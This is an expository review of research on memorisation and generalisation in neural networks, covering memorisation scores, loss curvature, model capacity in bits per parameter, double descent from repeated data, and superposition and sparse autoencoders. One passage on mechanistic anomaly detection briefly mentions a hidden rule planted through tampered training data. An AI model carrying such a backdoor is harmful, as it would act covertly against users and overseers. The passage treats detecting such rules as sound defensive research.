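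An experiment on images suggests that retraining only a network's last layer misses most of the memorised examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained 4,000 deep networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images. They found 18,099 images that networks were at least 25 percentage points more likely to classify correctly when trained on them. They then tried a method that was 720 times faster, in which they trained one network on all the images, kept its hidden vectors fixed, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This method found 38 memorised images.

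Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorising happens before the last layer. By the time a memorised image reaches that layer, its hidden vector is close to those of other images with the same label, so a score computed from the hidden vectors would tend to miss it. Olah's network had only one hidden layer, so the problem may be smaller there, but it would grow in deeper networks.

The retraining test also gives reason for caution about MNIST. Feldman and Zhang found that memorisation plays a much smaller role there than in CIFAR-100 or ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because the digits vary little and each class has many examples. Networks trained on MNIST could still memorise a few outliers, but showing whether these are the digits Olah found would require comparing the two rankings.

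On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of images at random lowered it by 2.6. Memorised examples can therefore help on new data, especially when a new image resembles a rare training image, but the polygon in the toy network does not help in this way.

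### Directions that few examples use

Researchers have also looked for memorisation in the weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured the *curvature* of the loss, or how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction. Earlier studies had found sharp curvature for memorised examples, since a small change to the weights is enough to stop the network reproducing them exactly.

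Averaging over many examples reverses the ranking by curvature. Suppose one direction in weight space has a curvature of 100 for a single example and zero for 9,999 others. Its average curvature is 0.01. A direction with a curvature of only 1 for every example has an average of 1. Directions that many examples share therefore rank at the top, while those that serve individual examples rank at the bottom.

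Merullo and colleagues estimate curvature in a large network by combining two matrices for each layer. The first is the matrix A from the leverage formula, computed from the vectors that enter the layer and divided by the number of examples. The second measures how strongly changes in the layer's output affect the loss. D* uses only the first, so it also counts directions that make no difference to the network's predictions.

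They tested the idea on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. At the input to one layer, memorised passages activated the lower half of the directions about 23% more strongly than ordinary text did, while ordinary text activated the top tenth about 26% more strongly. This gives some support to Olah's idea that memorised examples use less crowded directions, although the differences are modest.

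They then removed low-curvature components from the weights of three layers. Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages exactly, producing the next 48 tokens when given the preceding 64. Afterwards it completed 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that trains on a list of passages to forget left 60% of the quotations intact. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

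These results need two qualifications. First, a simpler edit that kept the largest components of the weight matrices, without measuring curvature, did about as well on this model (3.0% and 17.5%), though it did worse on the quotations in a smaller model. Curvature is therefore not the only way to find these components. Second, Merullo and colleagues used known memorised passages to choose which layers to edit, though not to calculate the directions.

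The edit also removed more than recitation:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Accuracy fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78% for naming a company's chief executive, but hardly changed for some common kinds of fact. Merullo and colleagues say they can only speculate about whether the low-curvature directions hold memorised sums or a precise method that few texts require. A direction that few examples use is therefore not necessarily a data-point feature.

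### Which examples, and in which layer?

Removing memorised text in bulk is easier than identifying a particular memorised example. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) examines smaller networks, where the Fisher information can be calculated exactly for each layer. The Fisher information is closely related to curvature and measures how sensitive the network's output probabilities are to its weights.

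Researchers added 500 images of random noise with random labels to CIFAR-10 and trained a network until it labelled every training image correctly. When they kept only the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, the network preserved nearly all its accuracy on real photographs but labelled less than 30% of the noise images correctly. In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and noise rose together as they restored directions, so no cutoff removed the memorised noise while preserving accuracy on photographs.

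Wrong labels on real photographs were harder to separate. With 10% of the labels wrong, the method worked best when Bernstein and colleagues calculated the directions from correctly labelled images alone. When they used the full training set and edited all layers together, the separation failed. The best version of the method therefore requires already knowing which labels are wrong, which seriously limits its use for finding them. Even in the first layer, wrongly and correctly labelled images contributed to the high and low directions in the same proportion.

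They also tested single images by removing the few directions to which each image's output is most sensitive. Noise images lost their memorised labels more often than photographs lost their correct ones. But removing nine directions for one noise image also lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images from 100% to about 76%. So the noise images did not each have a separate set of weights that could be deleted without affecting the others.

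*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also compares curvature with retraining, using curvature with respect to the input rather than the weights. One diffusion model was trained on 1,024 ImageNet images, and another was trained without the ten that the first had memorised most. The second model had lower curvature throughout training and memorised less by the end. This supports curvature as a sign of how much a model has memorised overall, though removing the ten most memorised images should reduce memorising somewhat anyway.

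### Special cases as a warning sign

Olah saw a use for the MNIST result beyond overfitting. If a network handles most inputs with its usual features and a few as special cases, a high score might reveal that it reached an answer for a different reason than normal. Detecting this is called *mechanistic anomaly detection*. It could be used to catch a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour on rare inputs, perhaps one planted by someone who tampered with the training data.

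He added that not every special case would be so easy to detect, and that superposition could hide some of them. By the leverage formula, the scores in a layer of 512 units add up to at most 512, so at most 1,024 examples can score 0.5 or higher. If a network stores many more special cases than that in overlapping directions, they can't all score high, just as thirty examples in a plane can't all score high.

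Olah illustrated the difficulty with Jermyn's network that stored four features and one repeated example. As in a pentagon of features, the two neighbours of the stored example can together produce a strong reading in its direction even when the example is absent. A detector has to distinguish this ordinary combination of features from the example itself. Olah thought this was not too hard in two dimensions but would be a general problem in larger networks, and that any method that solved it would in effect also solve superposition.

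Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that a detector needs to show only that something atypical has happened, not which feature was responsible or in which direction that feature lies. D* doesn't yet meet even this weaker requirement, since an untrained network flags nearly the same digits.

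## Do language models switch from memorising to generalising?

Researchers have no list of true features to check a language model against, so most have looked for the switch in the model's predictions. They train models on more and more text, or on the same text repeatedly, and compare how well the models predict their training text with how well they predict new text.

A good prediction doesn't show by itself that a model has memorised anything. A model that can do arithmetic will predict the value of 2 to the power of 100 whether or not that sum was in its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate memorising from generalising by means of compression. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, so better predictions give shorter codes. They compare the trained model with a *reference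 model*, which stands for the general pattern of the data, and define the memorisation of x as

mem(x) = log₂ max(p_trained(x), p_ref(x)) − log₂ p_ref(x).

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs 50, the trained model has memorised 150 bits of it. If the trained model needs 220, its memorisation score is zero. For artificial data, the reference is the process that generated the data. For real text, Morris and colleagues use either a model of the same size trained on the whole collection or the model that predicts new text best, which may be much larger. Counterfactual memorisation fits the same scheme, with models trained without the text as the reference.

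### How many bits fit in a parameter?

To measure how much a model can store, Morris and colleagues trained transformers on strings of random tokens. They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely ones, so a token carries 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens carries 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, it must have memorised some of it.

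The models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters and trained for a million steps. Each model with enough room memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.86 million parameters could hold 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 strings.

Individual models stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per parameter at 16-bit precision. At 32-bit precision, the average rose only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models used very little of the extra precision for storage. These figures are lower bounds because gradient descent may miss a better way to store the data, as it did in the toy network.

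The figure also varies between studies. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of around 2 bits per parameter, and Song and Ye got 0.785 with small transformers on modular arithmetic. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other data, architectures or training set-ups.

They trained hundreds of transformers and used the largest, with about 1.5 billion parameters, to test a prediction about *membership inference*, which means guessing from a model's loss whether a text was in its training set. From smaller models, they had fitted a formula in which success depends on the ratio of capacity to dataset size. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the formula predicted scores of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.55 on three datasets of increasing size, where 0.5 is chance. The observed scores were 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55. This suggests that the ratio still matters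 at that size, but the evidence is indirect because they didn't measure the capacity of the largest models directly.

### A peak where there is nothing to learn

On the random strings, test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity and fell once the dataset exceeded it. The fall can't be generalisation, since no model can predict new random tokens better than chance, which gives a loss of 11 bits per token.

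A model can do worse than chance, however. Suppose it has stored most of its training strings, and a new string begins like one of them. The model might give 90% probability to the token that followed in the stored string and divide the remaining 10% among the other 2,047. The loss on the true next token is then almost always 14.3 bits instead of 11. Once the dataset is too large to store, the model's predictions become less confident on both training strings and new ones. The test loss falls back towards 11 bits, the loss of a model that has learned nothing.

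The toy network also did worse at its peak than a model that has learned nothing, as did Cheng and Spiegel's image networks with random labels. The random strings are therefore a good test of where the peak occurs, but they can't show a model moving from memorising examples to learning shared features.

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, cut into sequences of 64 tokens. They removed duplicates carefully, because cutting the text creates new ones. The test loss again started to fall when the information in the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, at roughly 100,000 sequences depending on the model's size. This time the fall was real generalisation, because new text shares patterns with the training text.

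A test of recitation supports this. Morris and colleagues gave the models the first 32 tokens of training sequences, and models trained on very small sets could always complete them. Models trained on larger sets completed fewer, until they completed training sequences about as often as ones they had never seen. At that point, they could have guessed the training sequences they still completed.

The number of memorised bits also rose and then fell as the dataset grew. This is weaker evidence, because the score counts only what the trained model predicts better than the reference model. A small model trained on a lot of text predicts most passages worse than a large reference model does, and those passages score zero regardless of what the small model has stored.

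Morris and colleagues call the start of this change "grokking", although here the dataset grows rather than the training time. They suggest that a model which can no longer store every text separately has to share information between texts to save space. Adam Jermyn tested this storage explanation in the toy network, but his results favoured the recurrence explanation. The text experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because a larger collection of text fills more of the model's capacity but also contains more repetitions of every word and phrase.

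A model trained on far more text than it can memorise still memorises some of it. In a model with 20 million parameters, the most memorised sequences tended to have the rarest words, and 17 of the top 20 contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The collection had no duplicates, so repetition can't explain this. A Japanese sentence in a mostly English collection has few similar sentences to share features with, a bit like a toy example at right angles to all the others.

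### 3.6 gigabytes against 7 terabytes

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they put at around 7 terabytes on disk, about 1,900 times the model's capacity.

File size normally overstates how much information a text contains. The letter "u" after a "q" takes up a whole byte on disk but gives an English reader almost no new information. A model would have to memorise only the part of the text it can't predict from the general pattern. However, the 7-terabyte figure already seems to leave out most of the predictable part. It works out at 3.7 bits per token, while plain English text takes about four bytes per token, which would come to some 60 terabytes.

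We can estimate the information in the training data directly from a typical loss. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports a loss of about 2 nats, or 2.9 bits, per token for a model with 800 million parameters. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens contain 5.4 terabytes of information, still 1,500 times the capacity of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model would reach its threshold after about 10 billion tokens, or 1.2 tokens per parameter. The "Chinchilla" rule for making the best use of computing power recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, 16 times the threshold.

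This estimate extrapolates a capacity measured on models with at most 20 million parameters to a model 400 times as large. But it would have to be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand for the model to be at the peak.

Memorising also does little to lower the loss of a model that trains on each piece of text only once. Each batch is new to the model, so the loss on that batch is in effect a test loss. The same was true of the toy network when its data were unlimited. If double descent matters for large language models, it should therefore show up with text that is repeated during training.

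### When a tenth of the text repeats

Web datasets contain many duplicates, and developers sometimes repeat high-quality text on purpose. To study the effects of this repetition, Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiment, 90% of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a small subset that appeared many times. They varied the size of this subset, for example 1% of the data used 10 times or 0.01% used 1,000 times.

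Repetition did the most damage at an intermediate number of repeats, while a few repeats, or very many repeats of a tiny subset, did little harm. When a model with 800 million parameters read 0.1% of the data 100 times, its test loss was nearly as high as that of a model with 340 million parameters. With 90% of the tokens repeated, some models showed a complete double descent within a single run, in which the test loss fell, rose and fell again. With 50% repeated, the test loss had a long plateau instead of this rise and fall.

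Training can lead to such damage because memorising the repeated data can still lower the average loss. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0.

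Repeated data damaged copying the most. Transformers copy with the help of *induction heads*. An attention head brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving their models a paragraph of *Harry Potter* repeated eleven times. With only 3% of the training tokens repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, some models copied no better than a normal model a third of their size, although their general test loss was only as bad as that of a model 15% smaller. At the last three appearances of "Potters" in the paragraph, one very small network trained on repeated data gave "ters" less than 4% probability after "Pot", compared with more than 97% for a normal network.

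This resembles the toy network, where a repeated example took the place of a feature. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the pressure to memorise disrupted the induction heads. They checked whether the induction head in a two-layer network had become less active, or whether other heads were interfering with it, but found no clear evidence of either.

### Does the damage peak when the model is full?

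Hernandez and colleagues suspected that the damage peaks when memorising the repeated text is possible but uses much of the model's capacity. A later experiment gives enough detail to check this against the capacity that Morris and colleagues measured.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, also repeated 10% of the tokens but scaled the amount of training to the size of the model. At the worst number of repeats, the test loss was 1% to 4% above that of a model trained without repetition. This sounds small, but a little extra loss corresponds to a lot of computing. Their largest model, with 344 million parameters, did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. (They treat such figures as rough estimates, since the conversion rests on a curve fitted to six models.)

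As the models grew, the worst case shifted to fewer repeats of more text. It was about 1,400 repeats of 50,000 tokens for a model with 34 million parameters, and 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens for the largest model. The largest model's loss was about 3 nats, or 4.3 bits, per token, so its repeated text held about 20 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold 1.2 billion bits, and the repeated text would fill less than 2% of that capacity. The same estimate gives about 0.3% for the smallest model. Even the 100 million repeated tokens in Hernandez and colleagues' experiment would fill only about a tenth of their 800-million-parameter model's capacity.

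By this measure, the models were far below capacity. The comparison may be unfair, since Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps on only the strings they wanted the model to store. A model trained on a passage 155 times among other text may store it much less efficiently. Still, one can't apply the threshold for a whole dataset to a small repeated part of it.

Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduce the peak in a linear regression that leaves out some of the inputs that determine the label. As in the earlier regressions, the missing part of the signal acts like noise. This noise partly cancels out across different examples, but it is identical in every copy of a repeated example, so the model fits it as if it were a pattern. The harm is small when there are only a few copies. It is also small when there are many copies of very few examples, because the noise then affects only a few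 directions. Since a linear regression can produce the peak, the peak alone doesn't show that a language model has changed how it represents its text.

### The same passage in a larger corpus

In the toy network, the number of copies needed to memorise an example is proportional to the size of the dataset. Wei and colleagues built the Hubble models to study such effects in language models of a more realistic size. The eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Half were trained on ordinary web text, and half on the same text with additions, including passages from books, short biographies and questions from standard tests.

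Wei and colleagues chose at random how many times to insert each added text, from 0 to 256. A model might predict a sentence well because the sentence is easy, so randomising let them separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not harm the models' general performance.

When trained on the larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model needed more copies of the same text to memorise it in nearly all the tests. A passage from an obscure book left almost no trace in the model trained on 500 billion tokens if it appeared only once. A membership test based on the loss scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose to 0.73 with 16 copies and 0.996 with 64. Smaller models needed more copies than larger ones.

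Both results are in the direction the toy network suggests. For a fixed number of features, the toy rule predicts that a corpus five times as large needs five times as many copies, but Wei and colleagues don't report whether this holds.

Forgetting is another possible explanation for some or all of the effect of corpus size in Hubble. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with the passages inserted during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorised more than when they were spread throughout. Language models evidently forget text that they stop seeing. In a corpus five times as large, the copies of a passage are five times as far apart, so the model has more time to forget each one before it sees the next. The toy network could not have revealed this effect, because it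 saw every example at every step and had no time to forget any.

### Many passes over the same text

Repeating the whole training set most closely matches the toy experiments. It also matters more now, because the supply of good text grows more slowly than computing power.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens of web text. The test loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the first passes and then rose. Larger models hardly helped. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each used the best number of passes and learning rate for its size.

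The usual weight decay in language models is 0.1. When Kim and colleagues tuned this too, the best setting was 0.8 for their smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With these settings, the test loss fell steadily as the models grew. Kim and colleagues note that this agrees with the theory of linear regression. Strong weight decay had the same effect on the bump in the toy network.

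Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured how much repeating text raises a model's loss above the loss expected if all the text had been new. In their simplest formula, the increase is proportional to the number of extra passes through the text times the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the constant of proportionality by about 70%.

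Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found nearly the same relationship, with an extra loss of

0.0203 z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)N/U

for R passes, N parameters and U unique tokens. A model with as many parameters as unique tokens has z = 4 after five passes and pays about 0.09 bits per byte. A second pass costs almost nothing, since its tokens are worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as new ones. But the cost rises with the size of the model, so on a fixed amount of text the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* reaches a related conclusion, given in its title, for linear regression: the 2025 analysis also includes language-model runs with up to 200 billion repeated tokens.

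The order of the text also matters. When Chai and Xiong replayed each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, the loss rose by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the repetition counts were unchanged. The toy rule for repetition uses only those counts, so it cannot account for the increase.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares ordinary language models, which predict the next token, with diffusion models, which restore masked tokens. After 96 passes over a billion tokens, leaving out weight decay made the ordinary model much worse but hardly affected the diffusion model. One plausible reason is that the masks differ on every pass, so the diffusion model is rarely trained on exactly the same task twice.

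### Is there a second descent?

None of these studies of whole-dataset repetition reports a second descent. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) describe a U-shaped test loss curve. On 10 to 100 million tokens, test loss was lowest after 9 to 14 passes, then rose while training loss kept falling.

This doesn't rule out a later descent. Lovelace and colleagues stopped at 16 passes, as did Chai and Xiong on their main grid of models. The image network of Kubo and colleagues began its second descent only after about 7,000 passes, and Hernandez and colleagues saw the clearest double descents with 100 to 10,000 repeats. Few people would deliberately train a language model for that long after its test loss had started to rise.

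A second descent might also come from making the model larger. The 300-million-parameter model of Kim and colleagues was almost exactly at the threshold by the capacity estimate, because it could hold about 1.1 billion bits and its training text contained about 1.0 billion at a loss of around 3.6 nats per token. The model with 1.4 billion parameters could hold almost five times as much as the text contained, yet it did worse than a smaller one. But Kim and colleagues picked the best number of passes for each size, which works like early stopping and could hide a second descent. Their result shows that a larger model overfits when weight decay is too weak, but not what would happen if every model fitted its text completely.

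Averaging the predictions of several models also reduces the rise. Yang and colleagues found that averaging four models gave a test loss 0.16 nats lower than a single model twice as wide, trained with the same total compute. They explain the rise with a theory of models with fixed random features, in which the errors that grow late in training differ between models. Averaging E models divides that part of the error by E and leaves the error that the models share because they have the same data. This is consistent with Cheng and Spiegel's results for image networks.

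### Crossing the threshold without switching

These experiments test the toy account only indirectly. They support a threshold that depends on the ratio of data to model size, at least in small transformers, and a link between memorising a text and its share of the corpus. None of them tests whether a language model represents individual passages with their own directions when trained on little text, and uses that space for shared features when trained on more. Hernandez and colleagues came closest, but they measured damage to a general skill and did not look for the stored passages.

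The toy network gives a reason not to infer the layout from the threshold. It has about 30,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits each it would hold 108,000 bits. Recording which features are present in one example, ignoring their strengths, takes about 114 bits, so the network would be full after roughly 950 examples. This is close to the 1,000 or so at which exact memorising becomes impossible, though the match may be luck, since the 3.6 figure comes from transformers. But the best solutions kept storing clusters of examples, rather than features, far beyond that point.

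A language model that has just passed its capacity could be doing the same. Its test loss would start to fall if the clusters already helped somewhat with new text, and its loss curve would look just like the curve of a model that had learned shared features.

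## Does the account of crowded features hold in language models?

The toy networks also suggest that a network with plenty of data crowds its features into superposition. Language models are a natural place to look for this, because they predict one of more than 50,000 tokens using hidden vectors with a few thousand entries. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, worked out how the toy model's loss falls as it gets wider and compared the result with four families of language models.

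### Weight decay as a dial

Liu and colleagues kept the ReLU output model but made some features more common than others. In most of their experiments, the i-th most common feature was present with a probability proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α made the frequencies more uneven. Each example contained one feature on average, and each feature present had a strength between 0 and 2. The largest experiments used 10,240 features and between 8 and 1,024 hidden dimensions. Every training step used fresh data, so there were no examples to memorise.

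They also changed how weight decay works. A positive setting shrinks every feature's arrow at each step, as usual. A negative setting, or weight growth, pulls the length of every arrow towards 1. At a setting of 0.1, the network represented only the most common features, about as many as it had dimensions. At −1, it represented all the features. The researchers call the first case weak superposition and the second strong superposition. Changing the setting let them compare the two on the same data.

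Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the network leaves out. It equals their combined frequency times 4/3, the average squared strength of a feature when present. If the network represents the m most common features and α is above 1, this loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). At α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers it by only 13%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

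Under strong superposition, every feature has an arrow, and the loss comes from overlaps between arrows. Doubling the width roughly halves the loss for several kinds of data. If the loss fell exactly as 1/m, where m is the width, the exponent would be 1. The fitted exponent was 1.01 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 when they followed a power law and 0.89 when they fell linearly. Strongly superposed networks also had a lower loss than weakly superposed ones of the same width.

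### Why overlaps shrink as 1/m

If two arrows of length 1 point in random directions in m dimensions, the mean square of their overlap, or dot product, is 1/m. To see why, we can rotate the axes so that the first arrow lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first entry of the second arrow. The squared entries of that arrow add up to 1, and they all have the same average because its direction is random, so each averages 1/m. The mean squared overlap is therefore 0.5 in a plane and 0.001 in a thousand dimensions, where a typical overlap is about 0.03.

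Training can't lower this average much. For ν arrows of length 1, the mean squared overlap between different arrows is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1)),

a limit known as the Welch bound. For 1,000 arrows in 100 dimensions, the bound is 0.0090, compared with 0.01 for random directions. Training can, however, make the overlaps more equal, so that few pairs are much worse than average. In the strongly superposed networks, roughly m²/2 of the features, mostly the common ones, came close to the bound. The rarer features overlapped more.

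When only one feature is present, each absent feature gets a false reading of about 1/√m. The bias that filters these out lowers the true reading by a similar amount, so the remaining errors are of order 1/√m and their squares 1/m.

The law breaks down when the frequencies are very uneven. The fitted exponent was close to 1 or 2(α − 1), whichever was larger, so it began to depend on the data at about α = 1.5. Liu and colleagues explain the second expression by the rare features that don't fit among the first m²/2, but they could not derive the full rule. The rule is somewhat surprising, because when two errors add up, the one with the smaller exponent falls more slowly and should eventually dominate.

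The strong superposition in these experiments also depended on weight growth. Guo and colleagues later found the 1/m law without weight growth, but only in networks wide enough to represent every feature.

### Four families of language models

Liu and colleagues tested the law on language models by treating each token as a feature. They examined the output head, a model's final matrix, which contains an arrow for every token. A token's score is the dot product of its arrow with the last hidden vector. The models came from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families and had between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters.

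Every token's arrow had a length well above zero, so the heads were in strong superposition by the toy model's standard. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, within the range where the toy model predicts 1/m scaling. The mean squared overlap between arrows also fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy to fit a line.

The researchers then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted

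L = C/m^a + L₀.

The constant L₀ is the loss that doesn't depend on width, such as loss from the unpredictability of language. The fit used a separate L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection, but the same C and a for all of them. It gave a = 0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, converting a published law for parameter count into one for width gave a = 0.88 ± 0.06.

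An exponent of 0.91 is a little more than two standard errors below 1, but still within the range found in the toy networks. The overlaps are weaker evidence, because those between random vectors follow the same 1/m law. The overlaps indicate that tokens are spread across the available dimensions, but not that training arranged them to limit interference.

The exponent rules out weak superposition in the heads if tokens are the right features. Token frequencies have an α close to 1, so extra width would hardly help, yet wider models clearly do better. But tokens may not be the right features. In some theories of scaling, a model learns separate skills in order of their frequency, which gives the same exponent as weak superposition, α − 1. If skill frequencies had an α of 1.9, such a theory would fit these losses about as well.

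Another explanation of 1/m doesn't involve superposition. If many parts of a wide network do the same job with independent errors, averaging them divides the squared error by their number. Liu and colleagues reply that this applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, while language models have far fewer dimensions than features.

Depth complicates the comparison further, because wider models also tend to have more layers. In the Chinchilla models, the number of parameters grows as about m^2.5, where m is the width, so doubling the width comes with about 40% more layers. Liu and colleagues expect the part of the loss that depends on depth to fall at a similar rate, since model designers roughly balance width against depth, but they did not measure it separately.

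In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add that the analysis covers only the output head, not the intermediate layers. They think the match supports one interpretation of the head but does not establish the mechanism behind the scaling law. It is also unclear why language models have strong superposition without weight growth. One suggestion is that their training loss makes even a rare token's arrow useful, because the arrow can point away from contexts where the token would be wrong.

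### What dictionary learning has found

Researchers have to find the features before they can look for superposition in intermediate layers. They mostly use dictionary learning, particularly sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's hidden vectors by adding up a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. Each direction belongs to a *latent*, which is active when the autoencoder uses that direction.

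Dictionary learning has produced millions of latents, many with recognisable meanings, and some of them affect what a model does. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Chanin and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 2 2B, an open language model, to name the first letter of a word. Switching off one latent that was active on the word "short" lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the other letters, by more than 6 points. Switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's computations through such latents and judged the resulting explanation satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

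The experiment on "short" also showed that the dictionary's latent for words beginning with S failed to activate on that word, because the more specific latent had taken over its role. A sparse autoencoder is trained to use few latents at a time, so training favours merging the general property into the specific latent. A latent can therefore have a sensible description and a real effect without matching a feature that the model uses.

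We also can't tell how many features a model has from the size of its dictionary. Makelov and colleagues (2025) generated data from two clusters of points in 100 dimensions. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents did better on the usual training objective than the best dictionary of two latents. So finding more latents than dimensions is not enough to establish superposition. Finding neurons that respond to several unrelated things isn't enough either, because such neurons can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to give every feature its own.

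*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with ones that keep part of their weights frozen at random values. The frozen versions did only 3–8% worse when a simple classifier had to detect a named concept from five latents. An autoencoder whose directions could move only slightly from their random starting points preserved the language model's predictions about as well as a fully trained one, and sometimes better. Tests of whether a description predicts when a latent is active also show little difference between trained and random directions. Shi and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for a trained dictionary and 0.87 for one with frozen random directions.

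Trained dictionaries did markedly better than random directions in at least one test, where researchers edited a few latents to try to change a model's answer about which person a sentence refers to. So the critics haven't shown that dictionaries learn nothing, but many of the scores that made dictionaries look successful are weak evidence that their directions are the ones the model uses.

Dictionaries also leave out part of what a model represents. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden vectors of a middle layer. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that what dictionaries for open models leave out can be partly predicted from the hidden vector, so it isn't just noise. Some of it may come from features that don't lie along one direction. In several language models, for instance, the months of the year form a circle.

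### Features that occur together

The toy model assumes that features occur independently, but in real text, a passage that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the ReLU output model on correlated features of this kind in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of Wikipedia text, so the researchers still knew every feature.

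Researchers have found that interference can help. Suppose two features always occur together at the same strength, and the network represents both with the same vector, of length 0.71. The reading for each feature is then half its own strength plus half the other's, so both readings are correct and the pair needs only one dimension. If one feature occurs alone, both readings are wrong, because each equals half that feature's strength.

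With real text, the network produced clusters of related words instead of regular polygons. The months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months in which they tend to appear. A standard statistical summary of the word counts, made without a network, gave the same circle, so the circle reflects correlations in the text. Finding a circle in a language model therefore doesn't show whether the model has one circular feature or twelve correlated ones.

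The clusters were clearest in a network with 200 hidden dimensions. They were weaker at 800 but grew stronger again when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Filtering out interference for 10,000 words takes a vector of length about 1 for each word, so the total squared weight is about 10,000. A solution that relies entirely on correlations needs a total squared weight equal only to the number of hidden dimensions, which is 200 in the narrow network. Weight decay penalises squared weight, so it favours the solution that uses correlations. With independent features, weight decay made a network drop rare features.

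If related tokens overlap because they occur in similar contexts, part of that overlap may be useful. That would complicate the 1/m law, which treats overlaps as a source of error.

### Unknown sparsity and unequal importance

The experimenter chooses how many features are present in each toy example, but nobody knows this number for a language model. Once a network represents every feature, the number of features present affects the size of the loss more than the way the loss falls with width. The number matters more for whether other layers can read the features. According to a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that can recover any combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². A method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each hidden vector needs only the smaller width from compressed sensing, about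 k ln(n/k), where n is the total number of features. Going from ten active features to twenty would roughly quadruple the width needed for the linear map and slightly less than double it for the search method.

Sparse autoencoders also need a sparsity setting, and a wrong choice can distort the features they find. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report that an autoencoder with too few active latents mixes correlated features, and they conclude that many commonly used autoencoders have this problem.

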